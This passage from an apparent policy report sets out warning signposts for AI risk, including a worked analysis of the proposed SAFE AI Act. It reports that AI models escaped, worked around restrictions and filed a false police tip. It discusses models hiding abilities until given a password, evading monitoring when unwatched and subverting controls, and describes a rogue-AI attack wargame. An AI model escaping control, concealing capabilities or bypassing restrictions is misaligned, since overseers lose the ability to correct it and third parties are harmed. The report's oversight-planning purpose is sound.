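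Each warning that seems to come to nothing makes people less likely to believe the next one, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. But a good warning can also look wrong because someone acted on it and averted the threat. When an expected event does not happen, the signpost's owner should therefore record why. The analysts may have misread the signpost, someone may have acted on the warning, or the event may just be late. Only a misreading should count against the signpost.

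The more signposts a ministry tracks, the more false alarms it will get. If it tracks 40, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in any quarter, it will get about two false alarms a quarter, and only 13 percent of quarters will have none. If owners check every alarm against an independent second reading with the same error rate, the chance that any false alarm gets through in a quarter falls to about 10 percent. Planners have to add the time this takes to the reporting delay.

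Proctor describes alert fatigue, which sets in when a threat comes close and stays there. Proctor's example is a country whose economy has been a month away from collapse for three years. Decision-makers get used to the warning, and the staff on high alert wear out. Analysts who report every small shift also teach their readers to ignore them, but those who speak up only when a threshold is crossed may seem to have stopped watching. Owners can avoid both problems by filing every reading on schedule and sending a warning only when someone has a decision to make.

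### Change too slow to notice

Some dangers never produce an alarming reading. Suppose the number of tasks that a company lets AI systems do without human approval grows by 5 percent a month, and the indicator's owner reports any monthly change above 10 percent. The owner will never report anything, although the number will grow by 80 percent in a year and more than triple in two.

Proctor uses the term "creep of normalcy" for gradual change that goes unnoticed because each step is small. The remedy is to compare each reading with the figure from the day the planners made the assumption, as well as with last month's. The plan should also specify how much total change would require a reassessment.

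### Reluctance to warn

Analysts have to reach a judgement before the evidence is complete, but waiting for one more report always seems reasonable. Grabo thought that rigorous academic training could make this harder, because it teaches people to distrust the kind of evidence that warning depends on. People who have published an opinion also dislike reversing it, and those who disagree with their superiors may keep quiet even where the organisation says it welcomes dissent.

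She believed that in probably every warning failure, somebody had been right and had not received a proper hearing. That is likely true but of limited help, because in any large group somebody will usually have predicted what happened, and nobody can tell beforehand who. Her point still supports attaching the minority's view and reasons to a warning instead of blending everyone's opinion into a consensus.

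Decision-makers have their own reasons to delay acting on warnings. Israeli leaders received warnings before the Yom Kippur War of 1973 but hesitated to mobilise because doing so would hurt the economy and might encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) uses that war and Pearl Harbor to argue that planners should not count on a clear indication of impending conflict. Proctor explains that clear warning rarely comes in time because early evidence is too ambiguous to persuade many people, and by the time the evidence is convincing, most options are gone.

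Planners can escape this trap only by requiring less certainty. Grabo thought that a judgement in early December 1941 that there was even a 10 percent chance of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have led commanders to disperse the fleet. The drawbacks of dispersal were small compared with losing the ships. A warning should therefore give the chance as a number, so the recipient can weigh it against the drawbacks of responding.

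### Reaching someone who can act

Grabo's rule is that a warning counts only when it reaches and convinces a decision-maker. Proctor thinks analysts have not warned anyone if they put a worrying paragraph in a routine report and hope the right person reads it, and suspects that such paragraphs mostly protect their writers from blame. A warning should therefore go to a named person with the authority to respond, and a trusted adviser of that person may deliver it better than the analyst who wrote it.

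Older writing on intelligence tends to hold that a warning should lead to action, but the practitioners Proctor consulted overwhelmingly said it should lead to a decision, which may be to do nothing. The practitioners' view suits AI better. Watchers who are judged by whether anyone acts have a motive to exaggerate, and many people who watch AI already have strong opinions about what governments should do. A recorded decision to wait is also useful later, because it shows what the decision-maker knew and when.

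One page is enough for a warning based on an AI signpost. It should give the reading and its source, the assumption affected, the chance that the assumption is failing, any dissenting view, and the last date a decision would still be useful. The recipient then writes the decision on the same page. If no answer arrives within a week, the signpost's owner should be free to go to the next person on a list agreed beforehand.

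### Who watches AI now

Several organisations watch AI, and each sees a different part of it.

| Watcher | What it can see | What it mostly cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that companies let it test, sometimes before release | How companies use their models internally |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Models that companies share by agreement, and foreign models that anyone can download | Foreign models that their developers keep private |
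| METR | How long a task AI systems can complete, and some company evidence under confidentiality | Whatever a company declines to share |
| Epoch AI | Public test scores, and estimates of computing power and data centres | Unreleased models and research methods |
| AI companies | Their own models, staff and records | Their rivals' |

The two government institutes have technical staff and official standing, but they depend largely on companies' consent. The American one, part of the Commerce Department, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, but it needed no permission because DeepSeek had published them. METR is best known for a measure it introduced in March 2025: the length of software task that an AI system can complete half the time, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. It found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Epoch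 AI doesn't need companies' consent for most of its work, so its data are the hardest for companies to cut off.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself.

Tests before release also leave a gap, because a company may use a model in its own research for months before outsiders see it. During that time only the company is watching the model, and it loses money if it reports bad news. None of the five organisations in the table is responsible for combining the evidence from all of them. A government could arrange a monthly meeting to do this, much as the Watch Committee met weekly. Each participant would bring its log, and the chair would be able to report directly to a minister.

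### The false tip in Philadelphia

Companies can also be slow to notice what their own systems do. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable". In October the company disclosed the incident along with other unintended actions that Claude models had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most of these cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

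The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic described the impact of the incidents as minimal. That may describe the harm fairly, but the delay matters more for planners because it shows how long a company could take to notice an action on someone else's website. If an AI capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 40 percent in two months. A system that was attacking computers instead of filling in a form could do a lot in that time.

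The police could not have given the warning themselves, because a false tip from an AI system looks like any other false tip and only Anthropic had the records that would connect it to a model. In Ikani's terms, the case combines a failure of analysis with a failure of process, though the two-month figure covers both and does not show which took longer. Faster detection requires software that flags every action a model takes on an outside website and a person who reviews the flags within days, while faster reporting requires a deadline and a contact at the organization receiving the report. The EU's code of practice already sets such deadlines for serious incidents, but a single spam tip would probably not qualify.

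Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This removes the risk from those tests but also makes them less realistic, so the company may learn less about how its models behave online.

### How much of AI research does AI do?

RAND calls the share of AI research done by AI systems the most relevant leading indicator, a measure that changes before the outcome it helps predict. A high share could invalidate several of a strategy's assumptions at once.

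The share should also rise well before progress does. Suppose that AI does part of the research work in no time at all, and that people do the rest at their usual speed. If AI does half, researchers work twice as fast. On the crude assumption that Cotra used, methods then improve by the square root of that speed-up, because experiments still need computing power. Computing power itself keeps growing as before and accounts for half of normal progress, as in Anthropic's example of a ninefold yearly gain. The results are:

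| Share of research work AI does | Researchers' speed-up | Speed-up in methods | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.15 times normal |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times normal |
| 75% | 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times normal |
| 89% | 9 times | 3 times | 2 times normal |
| 95% | 20 times | 4.5 times | 2.7 times normal |

On these assumptions, progress hardly speeds up until AI does most of the research, and then it accelerates steeply. AI would have to do nearly nine-tenths of the research before the pace doubled, which is the threshold in Anthropic's policy. Someone tracking only the speed of progress would therefore get little warning. The table probably understates AI's effect on progress if AI also takes on research that people would never have attempted, and overstates it if people spend much of their time checking AI's output.

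The share of code written by AI is the easiest figure to disclose and the least informative. Google said in April 2025 that well over 30 percent of its new code involved suggestions from AI. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so this measure has little room to rise. If coding takes up 40 percent of a researcher's time, AI could write all of it and overall progress would be only about 15 percent faster, as in the table's first row.

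**Staff surveys.** In December 2025 Anthropic published a survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers. Respondents reported using Claude in about 60 percent of their work and being about 50 percent more productive, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a METR experiment in early 2025, 16 experienced software developers did 246 tasks and were allowed to use AI tools on a randomly chosen subset. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the experiment is still a good reason not to rely on people's own estimates of their speed.

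**Spending, time and incidents.** *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes that companies track how much of their research budget goes to computing instead of staff, how researchers divide their time, and how often AI systems subvert the controls on them. These figures come from accounts and records, so a company would find them harder to distort than a general impression. They also give some evidence of whether people can still supervise the work, which a measure of speed does not.

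OpenAI's 2025 framework compares the speed of AI progress with its speed in 2024. One way for a model to reach the framework's highest threshold for self-improvement is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. Anthropic instead compares progress with what it would have been without much help from AI. OpenAI's baseline stays fixed, but its comparison attributes any speed-up from buying more chips to AI. Anthropic's comparison separates the two, but nobody can observe a year without AI, so the result depends on the estimator's assumptions. This is partly why a figure of 1.97 against a threshold of 2 settled so little in 2026.

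In the table, an AI share of 85 percent gives a factor of 1.8 and a share of 92 percent gives about 2.3, so an error of a few points can change whether a company appears to have crossed the line. Planners should therefore set earlier signposts, such as RAND's figure of half of AI research, and watch several measures together.

Outsiders can see almost none of these figures unless a company shares them. Job advertisements and the pace of model releases are public, but a company might hire fewer researchers because it is short of money, or release models faster because a rival did. Companies object that full disclosure would help competitors, which is a reasonable concern for research methods but less so for a few totals. They could report the share, the spending and the speed-up to a government institute in confidence every quarter, using the same method each time. The institute could then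 publish only whether each company had passed an agreed level, such as 50 or 75 percent.

### Rehearsing the response

Officials who receive such a warning may never have thought about what they would do. RAND's Day After exercises let them practice on invented AI crises, each of which is also a signpost on the way to a transformed world. Girven, writing for the RAND team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, which took more than 1,400 hours of participants' time. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of runs.

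An exercise lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 people play the senior officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. Participants hear a briefing, ask questions and recommend a response. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they do it again. Some groups finish by working out what the government should have done earlier. Note-takers record which judgements the decisions depended on, and which capabilities and plans participants wished they had.

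*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, and that these agents are spreading around the world and taking over factories.

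The players' response depended on who they thought was to blame. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prevent a move against Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They could not prepare to confront China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, so they put great value on tracing an attack quickly. A signpost that shows only that a major AI attack has happened is therefore of limited use to planners, who also need signs that distinguish between the possible attackers.

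The players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. They doubted that the government could shut down selected machines, or that it even had a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure. A government would do better to develop the shutdown capability and compile the list in advance.

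Other scenarios exposed different gaps. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), China begins a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and then an American company claims to have reached it and asks for government support. Players in the six runs had to judge whether the technical claims were true, and wanted the government to be able to check them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants. They ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most urgent need.

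The findings record what participants asked for, and nobody has tested whether the capabilities would work. In the four Robot Insurgency runs, only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and 11 of those 17 took part in the same run. Most of the others were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, so the participants may share the blind spots of that profession.

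The exercises also begin when the crisis is already obvious, so they rehearse the response but not the detection of early signs. A ministry could test its watch by adding a faint, made-up warning sign to an owner's routine readings and timing how long it takes to reach the minister. The watch staff should know that such tests happen, but not when.

Rehearsal helps only if somebody fixes the problems it reveals. In 2016 the British government ran a pandemic exercise called Cygnus. The report on it concluded that the country was not ready for a severe pandemic and that public bodies needed to share information better. Ikani found that information sharing was still weak in Britain's response to COVID-19 four years later. Each gap that an exercise exposes therefore needs an owner and a deadline, just as a signpost does.

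## A worked example: a bill that takes 18 months to start

The proposed SAFE AI Act is a convenient test case for planners. Three members of the US House of Representatives, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline of it on 19 November 2026. Targeted News Service dates their discussion draft, a text released for comment, to 2 December. Most of the bill's measures would start only 18 months after it became law, so the plan depends on what happens in the meantime.

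### What the draft would do

The sponsors' summary, Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), lists safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties for developers of the most advanced models. States could still pass stronger laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) gives more detail. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, could also limit how fast capabilities grow and in effect ban fully automated AI research.

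The secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but nearly everything else would wait 18 months. The Act has not yet passed, and any bill that the present Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027. In June 2026 two other members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft of a federal AI law, and six months later Congress had passed neither that draft nor any later version. Guessing that the SAFE AI Act will become law six months from December is therefore optimistic. The main rules would then start in December 2028, 24 months from now, which is the shortest planning horizon that makes sense here.

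### Which assumptions carry the plan

The draft seems to rest on at least four assumptions:

1. No model able to cause a catastrophe arrives before the rules start.
2. The developers that matter are within reach of US law.
3. Evaluators placed in companies can recognise a dangerous model.
4. Companies disclose what the evaluators need.

We can see how much the plan depends on each assumption by supposing it is false. If the first is false, the emergency order is the only new federal tool available, so the timetable would have to change even if the rest of the design survived. If the second is false, the rules bind careful developers and miss others. If the third is false, the public may be worse off than with no evaluators, because a dangerous model will have passed an official test.

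The fourth assumption matters less here than in two rival bills, Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Hashim and colleagues note that both rely on independent verification organisations, whereas evaluators working inside a company can see some things for themselves. But the inside evaluators arrive only in month 18. Until then the secretary can halt a model only if somebody has recognised it as dangerous and reported it. Suppose a company would report the danger 70 percent of the time, officials would understand the report 60 percent of the time, and the secretary would then act soon enough 80 percent of the time. The emergency order would work in about a third of cases (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.34). These numbers are illustrative, but under any plausible set the order would be weaker than it looks on paper.

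### Will a dangerous model arrive first?

We need to define a catastrophe before we can watch for one. This example uses the FRONTIER Act's threshold, which *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, gives as 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Within days, Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced a bill to let the government order emergency action against such systems. Lawmakers can evidently write a bill in days, but they had not passed one by early December.

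A better signpost is the pace at which AI agents take on longer tasks. In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of software tasks that take a skilled person about 14.5 hours. The range was 6 to 98 hours, because the model could already complete nearly all the tasks in the test. METR's estimate of how long this task length takes to double had fallen from seven months to nearer four for the models of 2024 and 2025. If growth continues from the February figure, the task length would reach 39 hours by December 2026 at the slower pace and 82 at the faster one. Anyone repeating this calculation should start from METR's newest estimate.

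Nobody knows what task length would make a catastrophe possible, so the table uses three illustrative thresholds. It calculates warning time with the formula for a measure that doubles at a steady rate. The warning time must be longer than the response time, which is 24 months.

| Threshold (illustration) | Warning time if doubling takes 7 months | Warning time if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
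| 500 hours, about three working months | 26 months | 10 months |
| 1,000 hours, about six working months | 33 months | 14 months |
| 2,000 hours, about a working year | 40 months | 18 months |

At the slower pace, the rules start in time in every row, though with only two months to spare in the first. At the faster pace, they are between 6 and 14 months late. Starting from the high end of METR's range, 98 hours instead of 14.5, takes 19 months off each time in the slower column, which makes the rules late in every row. Starting from the low end, 6 hours, adds only five months to each time in the faster column, and the rules are still late. The pace therefore matters more than the choice among these thresholds, and unlike that choice, it can be measured.

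Competing bills set shorter deadlines. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes one that would have the Energy Department testing the largest models within 90 days of becoming law. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) allows 180 days for each of three sets of rules. If the SAFE AI Act's core measures also started after 180 days, the response time would fall from 24 months to 12, and the rules would be in time for two of the three thresholds even at the faster pace.

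Regulators who hurry may write bad rules. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), was still discussing the choices California faced in putting SB 53, its own frontier AI law, into practice more than a year after the state passed it.

### What it is worth paying to start early

The sponsors could leave the standards until month 18 and still send in evaluators as soon as the bill became law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. Placing ten evaluators in each, at $400,000 a year per person, would cost $30 million over the 18 months.

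The next table shows how large a catastrophe would have to be to justify that sum for a sceptical, a moderate and a worried planner. The second row applies Bayes' rule to the July escape. The 18-month figure comes from the bill, and the figure of five laboratories comes from the Institute's count. All the percentages and ratios that a planner has to supply are illustrative.

| Step | Kind of number | Sceptical | Middling | Worried |
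|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a model able to cause a catastrophe is in use during the 18 months | Illustration | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| Diagnostic value of the July escape | Illustration | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Same chance after counting the escape | Calculated | 6% | 24% | 67% |
| Chance that such a model causes a catastrophe despite emergency orders | Illustration | 2% | 10% | 25% |
| Share of those catastrophes that early evaluators would prevent | Illustration | 10% | 20% | 40% |
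| Chance that early evaluators prevent a catastrophe | Calculated | 0.012% | 0.48% | 6.7% |
| Smallest loss that justifies spending $30 million | Calculated | $250 billion | $6.2 billion | $450 million |

For the middle planner, the product is 0.24 × 0.10 × 0.20, or about 0.48 percent. Dividing $30 million by that gives about $6.2 billion.

Only the worried planner would pay to prevent a catastrophe that just reaches the billion-dollar threshold. All three planners would pay to prevent one on the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the world trillions of dollars. However, the sceptic's decision depends on a chance of about 1 in 8,400, which is too small to estimate reliably.

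The table also shows the effect of a further sign. Suppose METR's next two readings imply a doubling time under five months, and the planner thinks this is twice as likely if the assumption is failing as if it is holding. The middle estimate of the chance that it is failing rises from 24 to 39 percent, and the loss needed to justify early evaluators falls to $3.9 billion. A sceptic and a worried planner would still disagree, but both could say in advance how far the readings would move them.

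### Developers beyond the reach of the law

The second assumption could fail if a foreign developer published a dangerous model for anyone to download, or if thieves published a stolen American one. US officials could not recall the copies in either case.

The measure to watch is how far downloadable (open-weight) models trail the leading models. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated the gap at about three months on average. If that still holds, blocking an American model leaves about three months before a downloadable one can do the same things. The gap might be longer for a blocked model, because trailing developers often train on a leading model's answers and would have none to copy. A few months is still far too short to persuade other governments to adopt matching rules, which would probably take a year or more.

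A clear signpost would be a CAISI finding that a foreign downloadable model has the same dangerous ability that led the government to block an American one. Such a finding is nearly the failure itself, so it has high diagnostic value but gives almost no warning. Evidence of chip smuggling comes earlier but is weaker. In December 2026 Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over allegations that the company Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China. According to Hashim and colleagues, he said he was unaware of any diversion. Smugglers would have customers whether or not Chinese developers were about to catch up, so even a proven case of smuggling would have a ratio of perhaps 1.5.

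The hedge is to use the gap well. If a blocked model is dangerous because it finds software flaws, its developer can privately report those flaws to the people who must fix them. Suppose hospitals and power companies fix 20 percent of their remaining vulnerable machines each month. After three months 51 percent are still vulnerable, and after six months 26 percent. Better protection against theft helps preserve the gap, so it is worth paying for even if it gains only a few months.

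### Can the evaluators recognise danger?

Tests before release are of little use if nobody can carry them out properly. The Institute for Security and Technology assessed a different proposal, in which the evaluator could not block a model and a developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. It concluded that such a requirement binds developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. It also expects that developing methods for measuring loss of control, and training people to apply them, will take years. Eighteen months may therefore be too short to build the capacity this assumption requires, even though it may be too long for the first assumption to hold.

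If five companies each release four models a year, and evaluators test each model before internal use and again before release, CAISI has 40 evaluations to do a year. If each takes six people six weeks, it needs roughly 31 people working on evaluations full-time. The 50 people in the earlier calculation would have some time left for research.

Skill is harder to judge, and access to a company's private figures does not guarantee a clear answer, as METR's review of Anthropic showed.

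CAISI could find out how good its evaluators are before anyone relies on them. Researchers already know how to train a model to hide an ability until it receives a password. Someone outside CAISI could give the evaluators ten such models, mixed with ordinary ones to catch false alarms, and count how many hidden abilities they found. If good evaluators find 90 percent of hidden abilities, poor ones find 50 percent, and the pass mark is eight out of ten, good evaluators would fail 7 percent of the time and poor ones 95 percent. One failed trial would have a diagnostic value of about 13, which is higher than that of most signs in AI policy, and the result would arrive before a dangerous model does. The trial would still be weak evidence of whether evaluators could find an ability that nobody had thought to plant.

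The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would be a sensible organiser. Trahan's bill already gives it the related job of reporting annually on whether private verifiers are independent of the AI industry.

Evaluators will have existing measures to build on. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 creating a voluntary scheme for evaluating frontier models and getting early access to them. The White House has also given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Both measures offer useful protection during the 18 months before the bill takes effect, but a president can cancel them without Congress, as the Trump administration did with the previous administration's chip export rule.

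### Do companies disclose what evaluators need?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told the Senate in September that AI companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents". The groups want binding rules, so they had a reason to put it strongly, and named cases are better evidence. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* illustrates the risk of under-reporting with two incidents that came to light only later: one in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a software library service, and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

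The number of incidents that companies report is a bad signpost, even though it is the obvious choice. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that reports of escapes would fall if developers made models that stopped trying to escape, but also if models learned to try only when nobody was watching. A year with few reports is about equally likely in both cases.

Ecologists have a better method, which they use to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Officials could treat company reports as the first catch and the incidents that outsiders discover as the second:

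total incidents ≈ company reports × outside discoveries ÷ incidents on both lists

Suppose companies report 12 incidents in a year and outsiders find 8, four of them also on the companies' list. The estimated total is 12 × 8 ÷ 4, or 24, so the companies reported about half. The true share is probably lower, because outsiders tend to find the large incidents that companies would also report. This makes the overlap too big and the estimated total too small.

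Penalties can shape what companies do only if concealment is risky. Trahan's bill would fine a developer up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that hid an incident for 60 days could be fined up to $60 million. If it had only a one-in-ten chance of being discovered, the expected fine would be at most $6 million. Protecting employees who report concealment may do more than raising the fine, because it makes discovery more likely.

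Evaluators could also learn what a company leaves out from state reporting laws and European regulators. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, and the SAFE AI Act would leave stronger state laws in place. According to LawAI, the EU's AI Act lets European regulators share incident information with their American counterparts, though LawAI thinks the European duty to report also has important limits.

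### The completed table

The two diagnostic values in each cell correspond to the two signposts, in order. These values are illustrative, as are the response times for the second and fourth assumptions.

| | 1. No catastrophic model before the rules start | 2. Developers within reach of US law | 3. Evaluators recognise danger | 4. Companies disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Way it could fail | Task length keeps doubling every four months | A foreign developer publishes an equal model | A model hides an ability, or CAISI lacks staff | A company conceals or overlooks an incident |
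| First signpost | Two METR readings in a row imply doubling in under five months | CAISI finds a blocked ability in a foreign downloadable model | Evaluators find fewer than eight of ten planted abilities | Estimated share of incidents reported falls below half |
| Second signpost | A government institute sees a model break into a well-defended practice network unaided | Commerce Department confirms large-scale chip diversion | Outsiders find a dangerous ability in a model that CAISI had cleared | An employee's evidence proves concealment |
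| Dated reading | 14.5 hours, February 2026 | About three months' lag, October 2025 | Methods still years away, June 2026 | Two incidents, May and June 2026, that surfaced later |
| Diagnostic value | 2; 6 | 18; 1.5 | 13; 5 | 3.5; 10 |
| Warning time | 10 to 40 months | About three months | None, unless somebody runs the trial | None |
| Response time | 24 months | A year or more | Several years | Six months |
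| Shaping action | Start core measures after 180 days | Protect models from theft; agree on tests with allies | Train evaluators now | Protect employees who report |
| Hedging action | Send in evaluators when the bill becomes law | Repair flaws during the lag | Require a second tester | Use state and European reports |
| Trigger | First signpost: the secretary decides within 30 days whether to bring the rules forward | First signpost: developers hand over the flaws they know of within two weeks | First signpost: no model is cleared on one team's word until the evaluators pass a new trial | First signpost: CAISI inspects all five companies' logs within 30 days |
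| Monitor | A named CAISI official, using METR's data | CAISI, with Epoch AI's estimates | Government Accountability Office | A CAISI official who compares the lists |

A planner who followed the warning-time tree would consider acting now on the last three assumptions, because the warning is too short or never comes. The planner could wait on the first assumption only if the slower doubling time is right.

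### What the exercise would change

The main change would be to split the 18 months. The draft treats most measures as if they needed the same preparation, but a company can report an incident long before CAISI has a tested method for measuring loss of control. Reporting and the first evaluators could start when the bill becomes law, the simpler rules after 180 days, and the full standards in month 18. The sponsors could also write the first trigger into the bill, requiring the secretary to reconsider the start date if AI progressed faster than the sponsors expected.

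Training evaluators should also move ahead of any work that depends on the bill passing, because it takes longest and is useful under every assumption in the table. Congress could pay for the training through CAISI's ordinary budget.

If AI systems took over most AI research, all four assumptions could fail at once, as could those of many other AI strategies. The draft's power to limit the growth of capabilities is meant for this event, but it is probably among the measures that start later. A planner would ask the sponsors whether even a crude version of that power could start at the same time as the emergency orders.

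### What it could not settle

The calculations here do not establish whether a catastrophic model will arrive by December 2028. The link between task length and catastrophe is a guess, and a model might do great harm through a narrow skill in biology that a software test would never reveal. It is also unclear whether a commerce secretary would use the emergency power against a leading American company on disputed evidence, and past behaviour offers little guidance because no secretary has had this power.

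The exercise also makes a fifth assumption, that Congress passes the bill. The June draft has only one Republican sponsor. LawAI reports that Trahan backed it partly because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, so alarming news can win votes. A long delay before the rules start may also win votes, since it gives companies time to adapt.

Planners can calculate how much of a bill's chance of passing is worth giving up for an earlier start. Over the five years after becoming law, a bill that starts after 18 months would operate for 42 months, and one that starts after six would operate for 54. If every month of operation were equally valuable, the faster version would be the better choice as long as its chance of passing was at least 42 ÷ 54, or 78 percent, of the slower one's. A sponsor who gave the slower bill a 30 percent chance should accept a drop to about 23 percent.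 If the next two years are the most dangerous, the sponsor should accept a larger drop, but people who know the members of Congress would have to judge how many votes the change would lose.

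## How published lists and forecasts have held up

A table of signposts looks rigorous whether or not the signposts work. Testing them requires comparing older published lists with what happened. Intelligence agencies have used such lists for decades but have seldom checked them. AI forecasters have only a few years of records, though several publicly grade their own predictions.

### Untested methods in intelligence

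American intelligence agencies class indicators among their "structured analytic techniques", along with brainstorming, checks of key assumptions and the analysis of competing hypotheses. They promoted these techniques after misjudging Iraq's weapons programmes. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND review by Artner, Girven and Bruce, reports that interviews in 2014 found no agency that routinely measured how often its analysts used the techniques or whether the techniques improved the analysis.

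The team then read 63 intelligence papers, including some from the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for all the agencies:

| Sample | Papers | Used any technique | Used a set of indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 | 1 |
| National Intelligence Council papers from July 2014 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers from 2013 | 20 | 8 | 1 |

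The true numbers may be slightly higher because analysts do not always mention their methods. Papers that used a technique generally considered a wider range of outcomes, while most of the others assumed present trends would continue. But the reviewers knew which papers had used a technique, and they did not check whether any paper's judgements proved right.

Most of the scenario papers in the 2013 sample gave no concrete signs of which scenario was coming true. In other papers, some of the signs were too general to measure. Artner and colleagues also saw a weakness in indicators themselves, because analysts draw them from past cases that the next sudden change may not resemble. The one CIA paper built around indicators addressed this by explaining when a historical comparison is valid.

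Experiments have given mixed results. In 2000 the Joint Military Intelligence College published two controlled experiments on structured hypothesis testing. The method markedly improved analysts' accuracy in one and had little effect in the other. In a 2004 experiment by the Mitre Corporation, the analysis of competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias, but only among people with no professional background in intelligence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found in two experiments that people who developed scenarios made less accurate predictions. Heuer and Pherson reply that intelligence agencies write scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict.

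In the last step of the analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts name indicators that would later support or undermine each explanation, so tests of this technique come closest to tests of indicators. Dhami (2019) tested it on intelligence analysts. Those trained in the technique skipped some of its steps, and the evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed. They also judged probabilities slightly less accurately than untrained analysts. But adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaging them across analysts cut the error by more than half.

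A method for defining analytical questions did better in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs)* (2023). It helped participants spot critical information they might otherwise have overlooked, and their accuracy improved. None of these experiments tested whether analysts who keep a list of indicators notice a change sooner than analysts who don't. Indicator lists have been in use for more than 70 years, but the case for them still rests mainly on plausibility and experience.

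### RAND's AI indicators, eight months later

In April 2026 Sarma and colleagues published a table of five domains for governments to watch. Each domain bears on an open question about AI, and each has an entry on its current status. The entries describe early 2026, so readers can already compare them with later evidence:

| Domain | Open question | Status in early 2026 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
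| Fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) | Can current methods produce genuine reasoning, or will they reach a limit? | Expert level on some tests, but well below it on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath | 94 percent on FrontierMath, and hundreds of open mathematical problems solved |
| AI research | Could AI speed up its own development? | Tools boost productivity, but people direct strategy and form new hypotheses | Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI |
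| Economic use | How long does an ability take to change the economy? | Some workers are more productive, with no visible effect on national statistics | Still no large effect on GDP or employment |
| Investment in computing | Do returns diminish at extreme scale? | Training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | Outsiders cannot tell how large the biggest runs are |
| Sensitive capabilities | Has knowledge become the ability to carry out an operation? | Broad knowledge, but limited ability to complete complex operations alone | Two OpenAI models escaped in July |

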